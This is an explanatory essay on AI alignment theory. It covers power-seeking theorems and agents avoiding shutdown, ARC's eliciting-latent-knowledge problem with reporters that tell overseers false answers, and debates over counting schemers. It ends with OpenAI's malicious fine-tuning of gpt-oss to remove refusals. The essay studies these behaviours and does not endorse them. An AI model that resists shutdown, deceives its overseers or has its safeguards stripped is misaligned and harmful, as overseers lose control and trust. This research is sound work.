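Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent gets only that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. If the agent can choose between two states to stay in forever, it takes the better one, and its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With three such states, its POWER is 3/4.

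This definition assumes perfect competence. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so an ordinary person's POWER in effect includes the ability to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues see this problem and sketch a second version, based on the policies an agent knows about, in which the agent's power grows as it learns. But their main theorems use the first version.

A simple fork illustrates the central argument. The left path leads to one final state, and the right path leads to a choice of two. If a reward function makes left strictly the best path, the left state has the highest of the three rewards. Swapping that reward with the reward of a fixed state on the right makes right the best path. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. The general proof only requires the right side to contain a copy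 of the left side with its states relabelled.

Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" using orbits. An orbit contains every reward function that can be made by taking one reward function and reassigning its values among the states. Something holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it holds for at least as many members as its opposite does. They compare this to giving each member one vote, but acknowledge that some members may be likelier than others in practice, since designers usually try to write a good reward function.

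The result extends to shutdown for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Shutdown is one state where such an agent could stay forever. If it could also stay forever in either of two other states, more reward functions favour ending up somewhere else than favour shutdown, and the agent can't get anywhere else once it is off. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

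An agent can keep its options open without doing harm. The same mathematics suggests that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to smash it straight away, because it could not put the vase back together. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet understand formally when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

The state with more POWER is also not always the best place to go. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a state with POWER 3/4 or to one with POWER 2/3. The first gives access to more final states but is a detour on the way to most of them, so going there is optimal with probability only 1/3.

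### Replacing optimality with retargetability

The swap at the fork also works for an agent that always picks the worst outcome. If the lowest reward is on the left, swapping it with one on the right sends the agent right. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. It considers any rule that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of each outcome. The rule is retargetable if changing the parameter changes which outcomes it makes likely.

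More exactly, let *A* be a small set of outcomes and *B* a larger one. A rule is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B* if, whenever a parameter makes *A* more likely than *B*, *n* permutations of that parameter make *B* more likely than *A*. The permuted parameters must all be allowed and distinct. It follows by counting that in every orbit, at least *n* times as many parameters favour *B* as favour *A*.

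Turner and Tadepalli prove that this covers every rule that chooses between outcomes only by their expected utility, as long as *B* contains *n* copies of *A*. Such a rule might maximize utility, minimize it, or pick at random among outcomes that are good enough. A quantilizer also qualifies if its base distribution is uniform. The result doesn't cover a quantilizer whose base distribution is made up of trusted human actions, because that distribution would make some outcomes more likely than others regardless of their utility.

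A small example shows how little the choice of rule matters. Suppose the left branch leads to one outcome and the right branch to three, and assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes in all 24 possible ways. The left outcome gets the 4 in 6 of these assignments, because the other three rewards can be arranged in 6 ways. An agent using argmax goes left in those 6 and right in the other 18.

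Now take any rule that treats the outcomes alike apart from their rewards and always picks one of the four. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ be its probabilities of picking the outcome with a reward of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each reward falls on the left outcome in 6 of the 24 assignments, so the rule's average probability of going left is

(6/24) × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄) = 1/4,

since the four probabilities add up to 1. The rule goes right three quarters of the time on average, however good or bad it is at finding the highest reward.

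The table compares five rules. The slightly noisy rule picks the best outcome with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The very noisy rule uses 0.4 and 0.2.

| Rule | Chance of going right if the top reward is on the left (6 assignments) | Chance of going right if the top reward is on the right (18 assignments) | Average | Assignments where right is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
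| Argmax | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 18 |
| Slightly noisy | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 18 |
| Very noisy | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 24 |
| Uniformly random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 24 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem is about the last column, while the average of 0.75 follows separately from the symmetry. The two can differ. For example, the very noisy rule is more likely to go right in all 24 assignments but still goes left a quarter of the time.

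Neither result applies to a policy that always goes left, because it ignores the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli call such a policy "stubborn". A system that runs on fixed habits could be stubborn in this sense, and its habits would then determine whether it seeks or avoids power.

### A count over goals

The 18 out of 24 is a count over goals. A worst case over goals would need only one assignment with the top reward on the right, which sends argmax there with certainty. The result also doesn't depend on perfect competence, since a random chooser has the same average as argmax.

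If we know the goal, the risk depends heavily on competence. Suppose the left outcome is shutting down when asked, and developers have given it the highest reward. Argmax then shuts down every time, while the slightly noisy rule resists 30% of the time and the random one 75%. As with the four actions earlier, assuming a perfect optimizer would lead us to underestimate the risk. If the developers gave the highest reward to an outcome on the right by mistake, the order would reverse, and argmax would resist shutdown most often.

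Capability still matters, because an agent has to be able to reach the larger set of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room. Its policies stay there whatever items the designers reward, so nobody can retarget it. An algorithm that can explore the next few rooms might stay in the first room for a key, but swapping the key's reward with that of a sword in another room will send it out for the sword.

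Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, since much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to train agents for many different tasks. If so, power-seeking tendencies should get stronger as capability grows. The bound *M(c)* also rises with capability, but it does so because a growing share of goals leads to the larger set of outcomes.

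### Which goals training makes likely

Developers usually retarget the training process rather than the trained network. They change the reward function and get a different network. The theorem then applies to the range of networks that different reward functions would have produced, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular network seeks power. For a language model that follows instructions, one could treat the instruction as the parameter instead, but users don't write instructions by shuffling rewards at random. In both cases, we have to replace the count with an estimate of which goals are likely.

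Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to supply one. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, and they model that goal as a reward function that may differ from the one the developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game whose training levels always had a coin at the far end. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end of the level both fit the training data. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

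Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. The agent never visited this state, the shutdown state or any other state it can reach from here during training, so training did not constrain their rewards. Any swap of those rewards therefore stays within the training-compatible set. Suppose that shutdown is optimal before any swap. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it could visit some other state many times. Let *v* be the expected discounted number of visits to that state. If *v* is greater than 1, the shutdown reward must be higher than the other state's reward. After these two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the higher one *v* times by staying on, so it avoids shutdown.

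If there are *n* states like this, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to *n* goals that don't. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown (setting aside ties). With nine such states, that is at least 90%. The number of qualifying states depends on the discount rate. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever qualifies only if it can get there within 22 steps. As γ approaches 1, this step limit grows without bound.

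Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects a goal from this set uniformly at random. They list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. There is no obvious reason why training would make every goal in the set equally likely. The assumption that the new situation is entirely separate from training is also strong. If developers train an agent on shutdown requests, the shutdown state's reward is no longer free to vary, and this proof doesn't apply. The agent might still resist shutdown, but showing that would require a different argument.

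Their proof also keeps argmax, because the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says the result moves the idealization from optimality to compatibility with training rather than removing it. It cites measurements of power-seeking in gridworlds, small simulated environments made of squares, but leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. Gridworld experiments can show that the mechanism works in a learning agent, but they provide little evidence about which goals a large language model is likely to learn in training.

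### Turner's reversal and the replies to it

Turner came to think that people had drawn the wrong lesson from his theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he jokes that he is "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and names both of his papers as examples. He says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of the belief that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers.

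The post mainly attacks counting arguments about schemers, but its objection applies to any argument that moves from "more goals lead to this" to "training will probably lead to this". Turner quotes an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a sample of problems. Almost every function that fits the sample gives wrong answers to the remaining problems. Someone who counted functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new problems, yet real networks learn to add. The prediction fails because counting gives all solutions equal weight, while training strongly favours some over others.

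This is a serious problem for the uniform draw that Krakovna and Kramar assume. The theorems are still true statements about orbits, and a bias in training could make power-seeking either rarer or more common than the count suggests. "Irrelevant" seems too strong if someone knows nothing about how training selects goals, because the count is then at least a starting point. But developers do know something about how training selects goals, and that knowledge should carry more weight than the count.

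Turner's post concerns models that learn mostly by imitating text and then receive a little reinforcement learning, and he sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. A commenter asked about AI systems that reason at length and go through very long reinforcement learning on the outcomes of varied tasks, until they learn to pursue outcomes in general. Turner agreed that this could be dangerous: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Another comment questioned whether even the leading models of 2024 had received only a little reinforcement learning, since developers were probably already training them on the results of coding tasks. The more developers train for results across many tasks, the more plausible it becomes that a model has a goal that a change of reward would redirect, though even then the theorems can't be used to identify that goal.

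Other commenters pointed out that some systems do search directly for high reward, such as game-playing programs that look ahead through a tree of possible moves. Turner replied that this kind of search had not worked at scale. The dispute matters less for his own theorems, because retargetability doesn't require the system to search for anything.

Philosophers have since questioned how much the theorems would prove even if their assumptions held. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong form of instrumental convergence, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. For example, a Pac-Man player who avoids a ghost has more options than one who dies, but keeping those options is very different from taking power over humanity. To connect the two, we would need to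 know what options a real system has and what it would give up to get more.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic. It restates instrumental convergence in general decision theory and finds an important truth in it, but concludes that the idea is more likely to predict behaviour where agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. The 24 assignments illustrate a possible reason. A quarter of them favour the smaller branch when it has one outcome against three, but almost no assignments would if it had one against a million. A modest gain in power may not justify what an agent with a particular goal must give up to get it, whereas near-absolute power would help with nearly any goal.

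## Eliciting latent knowledge: a worst case over what training produces

Many networks can fit the same training data but behave differently in situations the data didn't cover. Krakovna and Kramar assumed that training picks a goal at random from those that fit. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make the more pessimistic assumption that training picks the worst network that fits. Their worst case concerns the network's internal mechanism, so they want a training method that works whatever process the network has learned.

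### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. Its core is a predictor, a network that forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate some of these forecast videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose forecast should get a high rating.

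Some of the plans it finds will protect the diamond. Others will swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their predicted footage will look just as good. More cameras would make tampering harder, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also aims to avoid a world in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

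If the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone tampers with it, something inside the predictor must reflect the tampering. People who could get at that information would only have to ask whether the diamond was still there. If the answer was no, they could reject the plan without understanding the trick. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to give such answers. The report covers only plain questions with a clear right answer that the model has the information to give.

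### Two reporters with the same training score

The simplest approach is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. Developers can train it on cases people fully understand, for example by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly about cases people can't understand.

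To show how this could fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables that records how each depends on others and can be used to infer unseen variables from observed ones. The two nets can have very different variables. The predictor's might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while the human's has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

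One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds which of the predictor's variables represent the diamond and converts its position into the human's terms. Another, the human simulator, uses only the video and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| Case | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
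|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A robber clumsily covers the camera and takes it | Yes | No | No |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters get every training question right, so they have the same training score. If the people labeling the data sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes and the direct translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues mostly set these mistakes aside and ask whether any method would reliably produce the direct translator even with perfect labels.

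### The builder and the breaker

They look for one by playing a game, which a researcher can play alone. A builder proposes a training method. A breaker then describes a way the predictor might work inside and a bad reporter that the method could produce in that case. The builder can reply that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would produce the good reporter after all. If the reply fails, the builder has to propose another method. The breaker has to show that the scenario is possible, but not that it is likely. The breaker also has to show that the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer even though the predictor has the information needed for the right one.

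One of the builder's proposals is to penalize complexity during training. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. The direct translator only has to encode how each human concept appears in the predictor. The penalty should therefore lead training to produce the direct translator.

The breaker replies that the human simulator's complexity depends only on the human's model, while the direct translator's also depends on how foreign the predictor's model is. The authors describe a predictor that represents the world at lower and lower levels, from solid objects down to physical fields. With some invented numbers for complexity, the comparison might look like this:

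| The predictor represents the world as | Human simulator | Direct translator | Reporter that the penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 1,000 | 50 | Direct translator |
| Molecules | 1,000 | 300 | Direct translator |
| Atoms | 1,000 | 900 | Direct translator |
| Fields | 1,000 | 2,500 | Human simulator |

The penalty works in the first three rows and backfires in the last. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes that the example isn't particularly realistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex, but its authors expect other mismatches between human and machine concepts to have the same effect.

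The builder can also try to exploit the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor presumably computes that a robber takes the diamond before it computes what the camera shows afterwards, so training could penalize a reporter for waiting for the later results. The breaker answers with a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as *either* the diamond is sure to be safe *or* people are sure to think so will finish sooner than an honest one.

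Better data doesn't guarantee an honest reporter either. A person could run the vault, tamper with it in ways that fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. These examples rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands.

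### What the counterexamples assume

The human simulator gives false answers because it learned to produce the answers people would give, and people would be wrong. It doesn't need a hostile goal, or any goal, to do this. The robber is hostile, and the vault system searches for plans that get high ratings, which is how a false answer about the diamond leads to harm. Christiano and colleagues say that every counterexample to ELK traces back to a situation in which a powerful AI deliberately disempowers humanity. That situation includes a planner that benefits from the false answers, but the reporter's failure doesn't depend on one.

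The counterexamples assume a predictor that knows some things people don't, since otherwise people could check the answers themselves, but this is far short of unlimited competence. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, in which ARC invited the public to play the builder in early 2022, lets the breaker make the predictor "arbitrarily large", meaning any finite size. In the table above, the complexity penalty already fails at the fourth row. The rigged-camera example depends on a limit to competence, because the bad reporter's advantage there is that it saves computation. If computation were unlimited, it would gain nothing by stopping early.

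The worst case in ELK covers only networks that a given training method might plausibly produce, while *M(c)* covers every policy a system could carry out, including those that training would eliminate. The question in ELK is whether any of those networks gives a clearly false answer, regardless of how much harm the answer would do.

### Christiano's reasons for the method

Christiano explained his preference for worst cases earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*. He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most proposed remedies depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how that changes as the networks get larger. He would prefer a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment, whatever those facts turn out to be.

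That is a much higher standard, but he thinks it makes the work easier in some ways. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. A method that works in the worst case must also work in simple toy cases, so a researcher can spend a lot of time on those. Such a method also has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* also raises the concern that a method that relies on people outsmarting the AI could stop working soon after AI reaches human level, with little warning and little time to find another.

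*My research methodology* gives a 25–50% chance of finding a method that seems to work by this standard. If the search fails, Christiano expects it to turn up simple cases in which misalignment looks inevitable, which would be valuable in itself. He also gives about even odds that no big theoretical insight is coming and only experiments will matter, so he wants theoretical and experimental work done in parallel.

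Christiano accepts that real networks don't reason in tidy Bayes nets or simulate physics from the bottom up. But he doubts that a method which fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning, since he knows of no method that works because a network is messy. He does discard stories that contradict themselves, such as one in which an AI simulated the world in full physical detail, which is impossible when the computer running the simulation is part of that world. He found that the same difficulty arose in a more plausible version, where the AI's model is merely less familiar to us than our own.

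An early version of Christiano's post called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure that should be avoidable. One commenter objected that it is the default result of optimizing for almost anything. Another pointed out that most bridges engineers build stay up, even though most possible bridges would fall down. Christiano compared the failure to a computer logging your keystrokes after you unzip a malicious file, which is common enough without precautions but which well-written code should be able to prevent. These arguments don't establish how likely training is to go wrong, but his method doesn't require knowing that.

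### Where the programme stands

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals that survived every counterexample so far. Some entrants tried to catch human simulators by testing whether a reporter was useful for predicting people. ARC's *ELK prize results* explains that training might produce a scrambled human simulator, which would do badly on those tests but still give the same false answers.

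The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* takes a different approach to telling a forecast in which the diamond really stays in the vault from one in which it only appears to. The idea is to explain why the predictor predicts a visible diamond in ordinary cases, and to raise an alarm when it predicts one for some other reason.

By 2026 this had led to the more basic question of how to explain a network's behaviour at all. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), puts the "matching sampling principle" near the centre of ARC's agenda. One way to estimate how often a network's output exceeds some threshold is to run the network on many random inputs and count. The principle, as the talk *Low probability estimation* explains, is a conjecture that a method that uses the network's internal structure should be able to estimate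 any such quantity at least as well. ARC has been studying it in small networks with random weights, and has launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimates for them. These networks have not learned anything, so the work is still far from handling a predictor that represents where the diamond is.

Opinions differ on whether the agenda will get that far. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director calls it an ambitious bet on the core difficulties and plans to spend six months driving it forward. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher explains why he became sceptical. *ARC's research agenda* (2026), by a mathematician who discloses that ARC had turned him down for a training programme, describes the target as catastrophic failures too rare for any sampling method to detect. If that is right, ARC now wants to know how probable a bad output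 is, even when the probability is tiny, whereas the builder and breaker only asked whether a bad reporter was possible.

Other work aims for less than a worst-case solution. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* (2023) claims that detecting tampering would nearly always solve an average-case version of narrow ELK, provided that people can robustly measure what they care about when nobody tampers with the measurements. A commenter doubted that such measurements are possible for most of the important tasks people want advanced AI to do.

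### Six reasons to think about the worst case

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that people assume the worst for several reasons and often confuse them. One reason, which he explains by comparison with cryptography, fits ELK well. When cryptographers design a way to send private messages, they assume that an eavesdropper reads everything, even though they know that usually nobody is listening. A method that works under this assumption also works under milder ones, and if no method works, they learn that they must keep eavesdroppers out some other way. The assumption is a research tool, so it doesn't need to be realistic.

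Cryptographers can define exactly what an eavesdropper may do and what counts as learning a secret. Christiano admits that a "plausible story" about AI is much vaguer, but says that modern cryptography also began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and developed precise definitions later.

Another of Shlegeris's reasons is that if the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as research advances, extra work helps most where the odds are about even. People who think disaster unlikely should then prepare for worlds worse than they expect, while people who think it likely should prepare for better ones. He also mentions projects that can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. If 100 independent failures each have a 1% chance, at least one will happen about 63% of the time, so it can be worth preventing even unlikely failures. Ryan Greenblatt added that people's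 plans tend to be too optimistic.

Shlegeris thinks the remaining two reasons are the ones alignment researchers most often mix up. In one case something is optimizing against you, and in the other you are choosing from a set that happens to be mostly bad. He wrote the post because he noticed he had been making a mistake of this kind himself.

### Existence and frequency

Suppose there are 100 ways past a set of safeguards and engineers close 99 of them. A system that tries one of the original 100 at random now gets through 1% of the time. But a misaligned AI that searches for a way through, and can find the last one, still gets through every time, because it needs only one.

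Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, doesn't search for harmful networks. Suppose it is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 networks, 100 of which are harmful. If a change to the training method rules out 99 of the harmful ones, the chance of getting a harmful network falls from 10% to about 0.1%, even though one is still possible. According to Shlegeris, the risk here depends on how common harmful networks are, because a network that training never produces can't do anything.

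I think the distinction holds up, but some cases fall between the two. Gradient descent still searches for a good training score, and sometimes a bad network scores better than a good one. The human simulator scores better whenever the labelers make mistakes. Training then favours it even with no adversary involved, so its rarity among possible networks is a poor guide to how often training will produce it. "Frequency" therefore has to mean the probability that training produces a given kind of network, however many networks of that kind exist.

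A gap may be harmless if it is too hard for an adversary to find, and Shlegeris accepts this as a reply to worst-case arguments. Whether an AI can find a gap depends on its capability, so a gap that is safe to leave open this year might not be safe next year.

A harmful network might also appear partway through training. If it understands its situation, it might behave well to keep training from changing it, and from then on the developers do have an adversary. The first question is therefore whether training produces such a network, and the second is whether the safeguards hold against it. Suppose that training produces one 2% of the time and that it can always find any remaining gap in the safeguards, so the overall risk is 2%. Closing 99 of 100 gaps leaves the risk at 2%, and closing the last one brings it to zero. While any gap remains, a training method that produces half as many such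 networks lowers the risk to 1%.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but they aren't evidence that ELK will fail in practice or that reporters will usually lie. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that simple training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. They reject the method because it *might* not, which makes sense because, like cryptographers, they want a general solution.

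### Counting schemers

Some researchers make claims about what training will usually produce. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power for a later goal (unlike a reward maximizer, which wants the reward itself). Hubinger and colleagues argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that there are more paths to this kind of deception than to robust alignment. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming discusses a similar argument, that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to behave well until it has power, whereas a model that isn't a schemer needs one of a narrower range of motives.

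These are counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if the space we are drawing from contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect Xs unless we have a strong reason to expect Ys. Shlegeris classifies the argument by Hubinger and colleagues as a claim about frequency. He says that if half of the networks that training might find were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of surviving.

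*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) sets out to debunk this reasoning. Its comparison with networks that learn to add, which Turner also used against his own theorems, shows that counting can give badly wrong predictions about training. Counting ignores how strongly training favours some models over others. Even if there are 1,000 possible schemers for every non-schemer that fits the data, training may favour each non-schemer by a large enough factor to offset this.

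| How much likelier training is to reach a given non-schemer than a given schemer | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 99.9% |
| 1,000 times | 50% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.1% |

The count is the same in every row, and it determines the answer only when combined with the factor in the first column, which counting can't supply. The count is also ambiguous, because it depends on whether wanting 1,000 paperclips and wanting 1,001 are one goal or two.

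Defenders of the argument can drop the assumption that all goals are equally likely. Carlsmith distinguishes a strict counting argument, which needs something like that assumption, from a hazier one. The hazier argument is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so scheming deserves serious weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Some people who replied to Belrose and Pope agreed that the strict version is very weak, and thought the hazy version was stronger but still weak, because an equally hazy argument would wrongly predict that neural networks fail on new data.

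Another reply is that networks generalize well today because researchers worked hard to find methods that make them do so. Before those methods existed, it was reasonable to expect failure, and nobody yet has an equally well-tested method for preventing scheming. This is a fair point about the limits of the comparison, and it supports being unsure about the factor in the table, but it gives no reason to set that factor to one.

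Experiments can provide some evidence about the factor. The CoinRun agent learned an unintended goal, reaching the end of the level, but that goal is simple and closely tied to what had earned the agent reward. It doesn't look like a random draw from all the goals that fit the training, which is some evidence that training favors simple goals close to the reward. We can't determine by counting goals whether a schemer's goal would be simple in a large language model.

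## OpenAI's test of its open-weight models: hostile goals, measured capability

A developer deciding whether to release a model can assume the worst goal and measure what the model is able to do, without knowing which goals training tends to produce. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model and run or retrain it, and the developer can't recall it, monitor its use or repair its safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

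### A hostile user with a budget

Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated the risk of misuse by measuring how often the released model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker can retrain a model to stop refusing, so they did this themselves and called it malicious fine-tuning. They first trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it stayed as capable as before. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They did not test AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from OpenAI's threshold and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

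On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. Human experts score about 20%, and the retrained model scored higher. Testing only the released model would not have shown how much it knew.

The imagined attacker understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. But it can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI acted as this attacker, using its most effective training methods. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the aim was to "estimate a rough 'upper bound' on the possible harms from adversaries".

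The hostile goal here is the user's. Once the model no longer refuses, its own tendencies and the process by which it picks its answers hardly matter. The assumption also covers people who mean no harm, such as a company that accidentally gives the model dangerous skills while retraining it for ordinary security work. The reasoning is the same as for *M(c)*, the harm done by the worst policy a system can carry out, except that the testers had to find out by experiment what the system can do.

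The test is informative about gpt-oss only because the attacker has a limited budget and limited skill. If the attacker had unlimited abilities, the worst case would be the worst thing physically possible, whichever model OpenAI released. Such an attacker also wouldn't need gpt-oss, so releasing it would add no harm.

### The scores and the release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed reasoning models, to be below High in both domains, so if the retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3, it should be below High too. Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained model's biology capability with that of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much releasing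 gpt-oss would add to what attackers already had.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written questions about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
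| Troubleshooting real laboratory procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four tests from SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not tested |

The study's outside tests came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. In cybersecurity, retraining made almost no difference. The original model never refused these tasks, and most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too early on approaches that were working.

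OpenAI released both models on 5 August 2025, and the paper says these results contributed to the decision. It concludes that the release may slightly increase the biological capability that is freely available but does not significantly advance the frontier.

OpenAI did not retrain the other open-weight models for the comparison, so it understates what attackers could already do and overstates how much gpt-oss added, which is a cautious error. But small additions accumulate. If every new open-weight model is allowed to score 4 points above the best existing one, ten releases could raise the best score by 40 points without any of them looking like a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

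### From the best attack tried to the best attack possible

OpenAI's testers found the best score among the methods they tried. Another method might do better, so their result is a *lower* limit on what an attacker could achieve. Turning it into an upper limit requires an allowance for everything they missed. Let *S* be the best score the testers reached, *e* the most that a better attack could add, and *T* the score at which the model becomes dangerous. The argument for release works only if

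*S* + *e* < *T*.

Suppose *S* is 45 and *T* is 60. If better data would add 5 points and better software tools another 6, the total is 56 and the argument holds. If someone invents a tool two years later that adds 5 more, the total is 61 and the argument fails, although the weights haven't changed.

The size of *e* is a judgement, because testing measures only *S*. Wallace and colleagues have some evidence that *e* is small. They tried several other ways of improving the hacking scores, and none added more than four percentage points. On a multiple-choice biology test, having many copies of the model vote on each answer didn't help. But they admit that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and they cite earlier studies in which agents did better when they could delegate parts of a task to other agents. All this evidence also comes from 2025, and people will still have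 the weights when better tools exist. By then newer open-weight models may have overtaken gpt-oss, which would reduce the harm it adds but not the harm that someone could do with it.

The estimate also depends on how many failed attempts an attacker can tolerate. Wallace and colleagues extended a curve fitted to their results and calculated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. That may be practical for a well-funded group searching software for flaws on its own machines, but hundreds of failed attempts on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

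METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release under a nondisclosure agreement. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, which concerns *T*, only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for High in biology in advance, but it did not reveal or explain them. Outsiders can therefore examine *S* and argue about *e*, but they can't check whether the sum is below *T*.

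That matters because the margin may have been thin. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was the test of finding errors in protocols, so a model's result on that test seemed especially important to its classification. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance, then retested all the models.

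The review had limits. OpenAI would consider only changes that it could make within 14 business days, although attackers have no such deadline. It also did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than the study assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result. Because OpenAI kept the retrained weights private, replicating the scores requires repeating the training.

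### Inability and disposition

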